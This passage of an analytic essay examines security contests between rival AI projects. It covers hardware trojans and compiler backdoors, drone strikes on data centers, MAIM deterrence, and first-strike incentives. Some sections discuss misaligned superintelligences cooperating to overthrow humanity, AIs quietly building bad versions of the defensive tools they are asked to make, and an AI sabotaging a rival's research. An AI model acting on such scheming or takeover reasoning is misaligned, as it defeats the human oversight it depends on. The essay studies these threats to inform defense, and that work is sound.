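Georg Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how to sabotage a chip without adding any wires or transistors. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to determine how each transistor conducts. Changing the doping in a few places can permanently hold a transistor's output at one value. They applied this to a random number generator based on Intel's design. The generator normally produces keys that take 2¹²⁸ guesses to find, and their change could cut this to 2³², about four billion, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. The output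 still looked random because the generator scrambles it with AES, and they chose the fixed values so that the chip passed its built-in self-test.

The A2 trojan, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues built into a working processor in 2016, stays inactive until an attacker triggers it. It consists of a capacitor, which stores charge, and a few transistors in an empty spot on the chip. Each time a nearby wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which soon leaks away. A program that switches the wire often enough fills the capacitor, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. Ordinary programs almost never switch the wire that often, so testing is very unlikely to reveal the trojan.

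Software has a similar problem. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that inserts a backdoor when it compiles the login program. The code that does this would be easy to spot in the compiler's source, so the compiler also recognizes when it is compiling a new version of itself and adds both tricks to the result. The attacker can then delete them from the source code. The source now looks clean, but recompiling it with the existing compiler produces another compromised compiler.

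### What inspection can find

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, published in 2005, detects Thompson's trick with the help of an unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program should do what the source says, though its machine code will look different.
2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

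If neither compiler contains a trap and both always give the same output for the same input, the two results will be identical. A trap in the suspect compiler will make them differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching trap. B could write the unrelated compiler itself, and that compiler can be slow and primitive because it has to compile only one program correctly. For its most important software, B could also avoid having to trust a compiler by proving that the machine code matches the source, as seL4's developers did.

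B can't make such a comparison for chips, because two factories never produce physically identical ones, so B has to look at the chips themselves. The IRIS project of the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang photographs a chip's circuits through its back with infrared light, which passes through silicon, without removing or damaging the chip. The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micron. A modern chip has more than 100 transistors in a square micron, so IRIS can show that a block of circuitry is missing, moved or much too large, but not that a single transistor has been altered.

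In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues used an electron microscope to detect changes in doping like Becker's. But they had to strip away the chip's upper layers, which destroys the chip.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler that doesn't match its source code | A trap in the source code, or in hardware that alters both results |
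| Testing the chip | Wrong answers to the test inputs | A trojan waiting for a rare trigger |
| Infrared imaging | Extra, missing or moved blocks of circuitry | A few added transistors, or altered doping |
| Electron microscopy | Changes to single transistors and their doping | Tampering with any chip B didn't destroy |

Designers can make inspection easier. Vitalik Buterin names IRIS as a starting point. He expects manufacturers to design production lines for critical parts around particular checks, with AI doing much of the work. Huang's handheld computer, Precursor, uses a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it. Nobody at the factory can know which part of the chip will hold the keys, so they don't know where to put a small trojan.

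Making a chip open to inspection can make it harder to protect against tampering. An attacker can aim a laser through the back of a chip as easily as an inspector can aim a camera. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. B could photograph each chip before sealing it.

### When rivals share a factory

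Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced processors, and all of them buy their most important machines from one supplier, ASML. A and B would therefore probably buy chips from the same factories, at least at first. If A could break into a factory's computers, it could alter the design files for B's chips without needing a spy on the production line. B could catch this by comparing finished chips with its own copy of the design, subject to the limits in the table.

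If A alters every chip of a model, its own machines will contain the same trojan, and B might discover how to use it against them. A could make the trojan respond only to a secret 128-bit number, but recognizing that number takes many more transistors than A2 used, which makes the trojan easier to find. Or A could alter only the chips going to B. B can make that harder by buying through intermediaries and choosing chips at random from stock meant for everyone.

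B can also examine a random sample of chips under an electron microscope, which destroys them. If A has altered one chip in a hundred, examining 300 gives B about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If A has altered one in 10,000, B needs to examine about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore detect widespread tampering but is likely to miss a few altered chips, so B has to make sure that no small number of chips can do it serious harm.

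To protect its secrets, B can treat its fast modern chips as untrusted and put the gate to the network on a slow chip that it can inspect thoroughly. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, for example, had about 1.2 million transistors, with features about a micron wide, and ran at 25 million cycles a second. At that speed, a gate limited to 10 kilobytes a second would have 2,500 cycles for each byte. A trojan in the modern chips could still hide secrets in B's answers, but the gate would limit how fast they left. B would also have to shield the modern chips so that a trojan couldn't bypass the gate by radio.

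B can protect integrity by running important calculations on chips from different factories and comparing the results. If all the chips came from one factory, they could share a trojan that makes them all give the same wrong answer. Availability is harder to protect because one hidden trigger could shut down every chip of the same design at once. B would then need enough machines from another source to keep operating. The factory's owner could do similar damage to either rival by refusing to sell to it.

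A superhuman B might eventually build its own factory. The first one would depend on machines made by other companies, and on the chips inside them. This is Thompson's problem again, since a compromised machine could add trojans to everything it produces. B could use some of Wheeler's remedies, such as buying the machines from unrelated suppliers where they exist. It could also start with large, simple circuits that it can check completely.

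## Can physical attacks on data centers, power and networks bypass digital defense?

If A only wants to stop B's chips from running, it doesn't need to tamper with them. It can destroy the data center or cut off its electricity, and no proof about B's software will prevent that. The disruption from a flood of requests ends when A stops sending them, but a burned data center can take months or years to replace.

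### What force can take

If A destroys B's machines, B can no longer use them, but A doesn't learn what was on them. To steal the weights by force, A has to capture machines intact, and usually while they are running. If B encrypts its disks and keeps the keys only in memory that goes blank without power, A can't read a disk taken from the wreckage. The self-disabling chips that Davidad proposes would protect the data even if A captured a machine intact and tried to open it.

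Capturing people may be more useful to A than capturing hardware. A could force someone who authorizes B's software updates to sign a malicious one at gunpoint, and the signature would be valid. B can reduce this danger by requiring signatures from several people in different countries.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that data centers built with existing technology can keep models confidential and unaltered even when advanced states attack them. The design relies on strict partitioning, one-way links and formal methods, none of which would stop a drone attack.

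### What a data center depends on

The largest AI data centers need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as roughly 800,000 American homes use. The electricity arrives over high-voltage lines and passes through large transformers, which lower the voltage. Manufacturers build most of these transformers to order, and some weigh several hundred tons. In 2024, US government advisers put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks.

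Batteries can run the machines for a few minutes while diesel generators start. But a gigawatt site would burn about 6.5 million liters of diesel a day, or some 200 tanker truckloads. B could instead keep only the most important 1 percent of the site running, which would take about two truckloads a day.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. A gigawatt would warm a million cubic meters of air by one degree every 1.2 seconds, so the chips have to shut down soon after cooling stops. Removing that heat by evaporation would take around 36 million liters of water a day. Closed cooling systems use much less water but usually more electricity, which makes them more dependent on the power supply.

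Fiber links are the easiest part to duplicate. Crews can usually repair a cable on land within hours or days, but repairing an undersea cable requires a special ship and often takes weeks. B can keep computing if every link is cut, but it can't serve customers or coordinate with its other sites.

Losing the supply of spare parts would weaken B more slowly. If 5 percent of B's chips fail each year and it can't replace any, about 77 percent will still work after five years. A blockade would therefore do more to stop B from growing than to shut it down. At least until it has capable robots, B also needs people to make repairs, and they may be unable or unwilling to work in a war zone.

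### The strikes in the Gulf

The clearest test so far began on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones, launched in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage in some cases (Fortune, 2026). At one site, the fire department shut off both the main power and the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media.

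AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that are supposed to back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, so many customers who had spread their systems across zones went offline anyway. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, among those affected.

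If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two of the three in the same year would be about 1 in 3,400. This calculation is reasonable for planning for accidental fires, but it is almost useless for estimating the risk from an enemy who targets several zones on the same day.

AWS first said it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity, then stopped giving a timeline, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that at the end of April AWS expected several more months of disruption. By then the whole Bahrain region was offline because a second zone there had failed.

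*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, but was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. But the law required some banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, so they could not keep copies abroad, which would have protected them best.

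None of these accounts describes Iran obtaining customers' data or gaining control of AWS's software. The strikes destroyed availability, in some cases permanently, but apparently did not compromise confidentiality.

### Power grids and undersea cables

Russian missiles and drones have damaged Ukraine's power grid far more than hackers have. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but they left most of the equipment usable, and workers restored power within about six hours, mainly by switching equipment back on by hand. In the first half of 2024, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity to missile and drone strikes, roughly half of its peak demand the previous winter. It had to repair or replace power plants, and rolling blackouts continued for months. Those repairs, small local generators and electricity from neighboring countries kept the grid working.

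Spare capacity can prevent an outage even when repairs are slow. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took 27 days, but the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and asking nearby plants to generate more.

Undersea cables show the same difference between damage and loss of service. When a data cable between Finland and Germany broke in November 2024, the repair took about ten days, but traffic moved to other routes and most users noticed little. A power cable between Finland and Estonia, damaged that December, was out of service for about six months, but Estonia had other sources of electricity. Tonga had only one international data cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the country lost most of its internet access for five weeks. Investigators have struggled to establish whether the Baltic breaks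 were deliberate, which would help an attacker who wanted to avoid retaliation.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this vulnerability, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each side expected sabotage, neither would race ahead.

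Sabotage would start with milder measures and escalate if these failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or chip supply chains. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) argue that the threat could therefore work even if nobody could tell who carried out the sabotage.

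Their case depends on AI projects being easy to disable. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take so much time and money that its owner might fall behind competitors.

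Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that a state could rebuild its data centers, move training to other sites, spread it over many or put it in bunkers. An attacker would also have to know what to attack and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centers is a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can produce sudden advances. It cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised US officials in January 2025 and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.

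The length of the delay matters more than the amount of hardware destroyed. Suppose B's computing capacity doubles every year, and A destroys 90 percent of it but leaves the chip factories alone. If deliveries continue as planned, B regains its old capacity in about 11 months. If A destroys the factories too, B may be stuck near 10 percent for years, but A probably buys its own chips from the same factories. A could also keep destroying new data centers as B opens them, but that would mean a continuing war.

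Another problem, raised by critics at RAND whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a threatened state might as well continue its AI program. Giving in would mean losing the program, which is about what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state by making it spend heavily on protection. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying no state would race.

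In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would hold the United States back. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack in ways that delayed US development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but the plan could fail at any of these steps even if data centers are fairly easy to hit.

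### Copies in other places

The cheapest protection for B is to keep copies of its weights far apart. If A has probability p of destroying each of k sites, independently of the others, it destroys every copy with probability pᵏ. If the sites also share something that A can disable with probability c, such as a power grid, the chance of losing them all at once becomes

c + (1 − c) × pᵏ

The table uses a p of 30 percent and a c of 5 percent.

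| Number of sites | Chance of losing all, no shared weakness | Chance of losing all, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

If B's sites all share a grid, going from five sites to ten hardly helps, just as extra layers of digital defense don't help against a flaw that defeats them all. Putting one site on a different grid helps far more. A blackout doesn't erase disks, so a shared grid mainly threatens B's ability to keep running. A shared supplier is a slower threat, because B may be unable to rebuild any site if that supplier stops delivering.

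Extra copies also give A more chances to steal the weights. If A has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each site, storing full copies at five sites gives it about a 4.9 percent chance of getting the weights. The two-of-five secret sharing described earlier cuts that to about 0.1 percent, but B then loses the weights if fewer than two sites survive. If p is 30 percent and the sites share no weakness, B has about a 3 percent chance of losing the weights, compared with 0.24 percent for full copies.

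B can fix this by adding sites. If B stores shares at ten sites and any two shares are enough to recover the data, the chance of loss is about 0.014 percent and the chance of theft is about 0.4 percent. Both are lower than with five full copies, but this method works only for backups.

The sites must also agree on decisions, such as which software to install. If A cuts the links between them, two groups of sites could make conflicting decisions. B can prevent this by requiring a majority of all sites to approve each decision, since two separate groups can't both contain a majority. Five sites can then lose two and still make decisions. They can tolerate only one captured site that sends false messages, because reaching agreement over links that A can delay requires more than three times as many sites as A has captured. If each of the five sites holds a full copy of B's data, the data survives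 the destruction of four sites, but B can no longer make joint decisions after losing three.

Storing another copy of a terabyte of data costs very little, while a second gigawatt data center costs tens of billions of dollars. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for spare computing capacity to keep services going after an attack, but notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. It recommends at least $500 billion in extra computing investment by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. B can therefore become very hard to erase long before it could lose half its data centers without slowing down.

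### Bunkers, generators and interceptors

B could build underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering this after the strikes. Rock can protect the chips, but the site still has to bring in electricity and release a gigawatt of heat at the surface, so A could shut it down by damaging the equipment above ground. B would keep its chips but have to replace pipes and transformers, and a stock of spare transformers would shorten the outage considerably.

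Generating power on site removes the dependence on the public grid, but a gas plant depends on a pipeline and is itself another large target. Splitting a gigawatt data center into a hundred 10-megawatt sites would make each site easier to supply and harder to find. But training one model across many distant sites requires a great deal of communication, which makes training slower or more expensive.

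B could also shoot down what A sends. Suppose A launches 100 drones and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If B can fire up to five interceptors at each drone, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one drone gets through. Firing all five at once would use 500 interceptors. If B has time to check the result of each shot before firing again, it needs only about 125 on average. Faster sensors and better coordination, which a superhuman AI could provide, would help B stop the same attack with far fewer interceptors.

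Cost may still favor the attacker. If each drone costs $50,000 and each interceptor $200,000, A spends $5 million on the attack and B spends about $25 million stopping it. B might be willing to pay that to save a data center worth tens of billions, but A can attack again and choose which site to hit. B has to protect all its important sites or accept losing some.

### When digital defenses work

Strong digital defenses could make physical attacks more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, and describes that situation as dangerously unstable. A state that could no longer secretly corrupt a rival's training run would have to choose between bombing the rival's data centers and doing nothing.

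For this reason, some people who favor MAIM want to limit defense. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to a US race for superintelligence might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see and disrupt their work without missiles. Weaker security would also make the weights easier for others to steal, including criminals and states with no interest in a stable balance.

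Other researchers at RAND recommend more resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should be able to withstand attacks on its AI industry, just as nuclear powers made sure their weapons could survive a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

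The two camps may disagree more about bunkers than about backups. Scattered copies of the weights and a small protected core would let B survive an attack, but not train much larger models while its main data centers were in ruins. A rival worried about B's growth could still slow it by threatening those data centers. But B would have less reason to fear that a surprise attack would wipe it out, and so less reason to attack first.

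## Would a defensive end state arrive in time to matter?

Suppose defense wins in the end, and B will eventually run formally verified software on trustworthy hardware, with copies in many places. A can still attack before then. If A is well ahead during those years, B may not survive to benefit.

### Starting behind

Suppose B's software has 100 vulnerabilities, of which A has found all and B has found 80. In the model from *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, A then has 100 × (100 − 80) / 100 = 20 zero-days. If A had also found only 80, it would expect to have 16. A's greater ability therefore adds only four zero-days, and B is exposed mainly because it has missed 20 flaws.

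The model covers a single round of searching, so it doesn't show how the contest changes over time. To include time, suppose A and B each find ten flaws a month and B fixes each one immediately. At that rate, B's 80 flaws against A's 100 represent a two-month lag. The table gives the results for other lags, counting from the month A starts searching.

| When B starts searching | A's peak number of zero-days | When A has none left |
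|---|---|---|
| 3 months before A | 12 | Month 7 |
| At the same time | 25 | Month 10 |
| 3 months after A | 42 | Month 13 |
| 6 months after A | 64 | Month 16 |

A six-month lag delays the end state by only six months, but it more than doubles A's peak number of zero-days. The table also assumes that B can recognize every flaw A can. If some flaws are too subtle for B, it can't catch up by searching longer and needs a better model.

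A three-month head start halves the peak, which is the argument for giving defenders new AI systems first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that AI developers give early access to "Keystone Defenders", mature organizations on which much of the digital world depends. These organizations could find flaws in their software before releasing it, instead of waiting for users to install patches, which can take several months. Anthropic likewise hopes Project Glasswing will help give defenders "a durable advantage". But finding flaws first helps much less if fixing them takes longer than the head start lasts, as it did for most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported in 2026.

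Cost can put a defender behind even if it has the same AI as the attacker. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the most powerful AI across their whole attack surface, while attackers can concentrate it on one part. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. At that price, a defender would pay up to $100 million to search 5,000 such programs, while an attacker could search only the most promising one for under $20,000. Defenders can share the cost of searching widely used software, but the owner of a custom-built system has to pay for the whole search.

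### When a few months matter

If B already runs formally verified software, a six-month lag behind A does little to weaken the properties B has proved. But A might use that time to break an assumption the proofs rely on, for example by discovering another hardware effect like Rowhammer.

The lag could be fatal if B is still searching for flaws when A attacks. A needs only one suitable zero-day and enough time to use it, which might be minutes if A wants to wipe B's disks. A could also use its access to sabotage B's research, making a six-month lag permanent.

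Good security can make leads last longer. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if well-resourced rivals can steal a leader's weights, they can keep catching up, so nobody is likely to get far ahead. Once companies can protect their weights, a rival has to catch up through its own research. The paper gives one reason to think this is feasible. Computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than reaching it. The paper also argues that an AI with a decisive advantage over today's systems might not have one over a rival only slightly behind.

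### The argument over a six-month lead

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the most powerful AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In a reply that Kokotajlo posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2025, Buterin hopes that slightly weaker AIs could protect everyone else, but he concedes that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead".

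Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack, but fears that it would lose if it were six months behind its adversary. The stronger AI might think of an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's defenses. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects that the work needed to make an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

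The researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems fine, because taking over the world would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Kokotajlo and Davidson could both be right about different attacks. If A needs three years to build a robot army, B has time to see the factories going up and respond. But A might need only an afternoon to break into B's computers, and B could then be unable to stop the factories. Davidson's reply works only if B's computers stay secure through those first months, and proved software would help considerably with that.

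Abram Demski objects that in this scenario AIs would build all the defensive tools, and the best AIs would all be allied with each other. If a tool threatened their plans, they could fail to build it or build a bad version. Even hundreds of competing AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

This is partly a security problem. Machine-checked proofs give people some protection against bad tools, but they can't make an AI build a tool it would rather not build. Whether it builds the tool depends on who controls the AIs. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the most promising defensive projects, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that this would persuade enough people to act. He argues that outside experts could already list reforms that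 AI companies have neglected, and nobody treats those omissions as proof of bad intent.

Lukas Finnveden expects that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Even perfect security between them wouldn't protect people in that case. Davidson answers that one of the AIs could make a deal with humans and inform on the others. Humans can back their promises with legal institutions, whereas AIs that plan to break the law have little reason to trust each other. Finnveden doubts that humans would offer a large enough share of future resources, or that they could always tell which AI was being honest.

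Kokotajlo's point that a secure power grid can't defeat a much larger robot army is also about relative power. Both his point and Finnveden's objection count against the claim that secure software would save people, not against Buterin's more basic claim that software can become secure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questions whether people build defenses in time. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before chatbots began to cause it. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since it gave defenders a powerful bug finder before the public could use it. But Anthropic's researchers warned at its launch that the transition might be "tumultuous" and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

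### Replacing old systems

Even if a perfect replacement for every program existed tomorrow, old software would remain in use for years. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. The problem is worse for the computers that control machinery in power stations, factories and waterworks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15 percent of organizations patched such systems at least monthly. Nearly half cited a shortage of staff or expertise as a major barrier, and nearly half cited worries about downtime.

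AI could remove the shortage of expertise, but replacing systems would still require downtime. Suppose a power company can replace a plant's controllers only during a maintenance shutdown, and each plant has one every two years. Replacing the controllers at every plant would then take up to two years, even if AI wrote and verified the new software in an hour. The company could install new controllers alongside the old ones and switch over quickly, but it would have to buy a second set of equipment. It would also need to find out what the old system does, including undocumented behavior that other machines depend on.

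A cheaper temporary fix is to put a small verified filter in front of each old controller. If the controller needs to accept only ten commands from the network, the filter can block everything else, so most of the controller's flaws become unreachable. The filter can't stop an attacker who misuses one of the ten permitted commands, or someone who plugs a device directly into the controller.

An AI that built its own machines from scratch could avoid most of this. It would have no old programs to imitate, and it could design its hardware and software together so that both were easy to verify. But it would have to run on less trustworthy machines until its first chips were ready.

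B would also depend on other people's old systems. Its computers might be secure years before the power grid that supplies them, and A could attack the grid instead. B could build its own power plants, but its customers and the people who authorize its updates would still rely on old systems, and A could threaten their water supply to influence B. The defensive end state could therefore arrive much earlier for a few AI data centers than for everyone else.

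### The reason to attack early

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of striking first as separate from the offense-defense balance. Defense can be favored in the long run even if whoever attacks first has an advantage over the next few months. If A and B start searching together at the speeds in the table, A's supply of zero-days peaks in month 5 and is gone by month 10. If A foresees this, it has a reason to attack before its supply shrinks.

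Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when to use such an exploit. The stakes vary from year to year like the roll of a die, so an attack gains between 1 and 6 points. The attacker uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Let u be the chance of that in a given year and G the average gain when it happens. An exploit has a chance S of surviving a year in which the attacker uses it ("stealth") and a chance P of surviving one in which the attacker doesn't ("persistence"). If next year's gains count for 90 percent of this year's, the exploit's value V satisfies

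V = u × (G + 0.9 × S × V) + (1 − u) × 0.9 × P × V

The attacker chooses the threshold that makes V largest. When S is half of P, an exploit that can expire only if used is worth saving until the stakes reach 4. If persistence is 80 percent, the best threshold falls to 3. If it is 10 percent, the best threshold is 1, so the attacker should use the exploit immediately, whatever the stakes.

Axelrod and Iliev put persistence close to 100 percent for flaws in Chrome and Firefox, because other researchers had rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of them over three years. As defenders approach saturation, persistence falls toward zero. Attackers who once had reason to save their best exploits for a crisis would then have reason to use them early. (Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that some of the model's quantities are hard to measure, and offer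 a simpler model.)

A rational attacker wouldn't necessarily start a war over an expiring exploit. In the die example every attack gains something, but if retaliation takes 3 points from the attacker, attacking at stakes of 1 or 2 is a loss, however soon the exploit will expire. An attacker is more likely to use expiring exploits for quiet spying, or to attack early if it thinks one attack could prevent retaliation. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to the US Senate, discusses the second possibility. The Washington Times (2025) quotes it as describing a "splendid first cyber strike" that disables the victim's ability to strike back.

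AI would also make it easier to attack at short notice. Withers notes that sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which may help explain why they played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that carried out every step itself could prepare an attack much faster, so it could exploit even a short period of weakness.

The side that is ahead may have the strongest reason to strike. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war over advanced AI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, war is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting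 advantage for whoever develops it first.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two rivals can each believe they would win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

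### When waiting is better

A has less reason to attack early if it doubts the attack will work. Suppose a successful attack prevents retaliation and gains A 100 points, while a failed one loses it 300. With a 90 percent chance of success, A expects to gain 60 points. With a 70 percent chance, it expects to lose 20. It breaks even at 75 percent.

B can make A doubt that its exploits will still work by fixing flaws without announcing it and by changing its systems unpredictably. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that no AI can predict a private coin flip, because it can't get the information it would need. If B chooses at random each night among five separately written versions of a program, and A has exploits for three, A's chance of success the next day is 60 percent. A could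 test its exploits first, but each test might reveal them to B.

Fearon also argues that an attempt to disarm an opponent is a "one off" that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If A has to disable 20 separate systems to prevent retaliation and has a 95 percent chance with each, its chance of disabling them all is only 36 percent. At 99 percent each, it is still 82 percent. These figures assume that the systems fail independently. A shared flaw would make the attack much easier, so B should keep some means of retaliation that doesn't depend on the same software as the rest.

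Backups reduce what A gains from a successful attack. If B can recover quickly from copies stored elsewhere, success might be worth 20 points instead of 100. Even with a 90 percent chance of success, A would then expect to lose 12 points. Buterin similarly argues that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it has a lot to lose.

None of this helps much if A fears B itself more than losing its exploits. If A expects B to overpower it within two years, doing nothing is also dangerous, and A might strike with a 70 percent chance of success. In the same Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage warns that the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming if the strategic balance can change within weeks or months. Removing that pressure would require giving A some assurance that it will also be safe once B's defenses are complete.

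Backups and uncertainty also do little to discourage spying. B can't make a secret secret again once A has copied it, and A may suffer very little from a failed attempt if B doesn't notice it or can't tell who was responsible. A therefore has good reason to steal B's weights before B's defenses are ready.

A can also break in early and wait. Withers reports that US intelligence agencies have found Chinese hackers in American critical infrastructure and believe the hackers are preparing to disrupt it in a future crisis. Fixing the flaw that let A in doesn't remove anything A has left inside. An intruder that arrived in month 5 could still be there in month 10, after B has fixed its last vulnerability. Before B can rely on its finished defenses, it has to reinstall everything from copies that A has never been able to alter, on hardware that A has never controlled.
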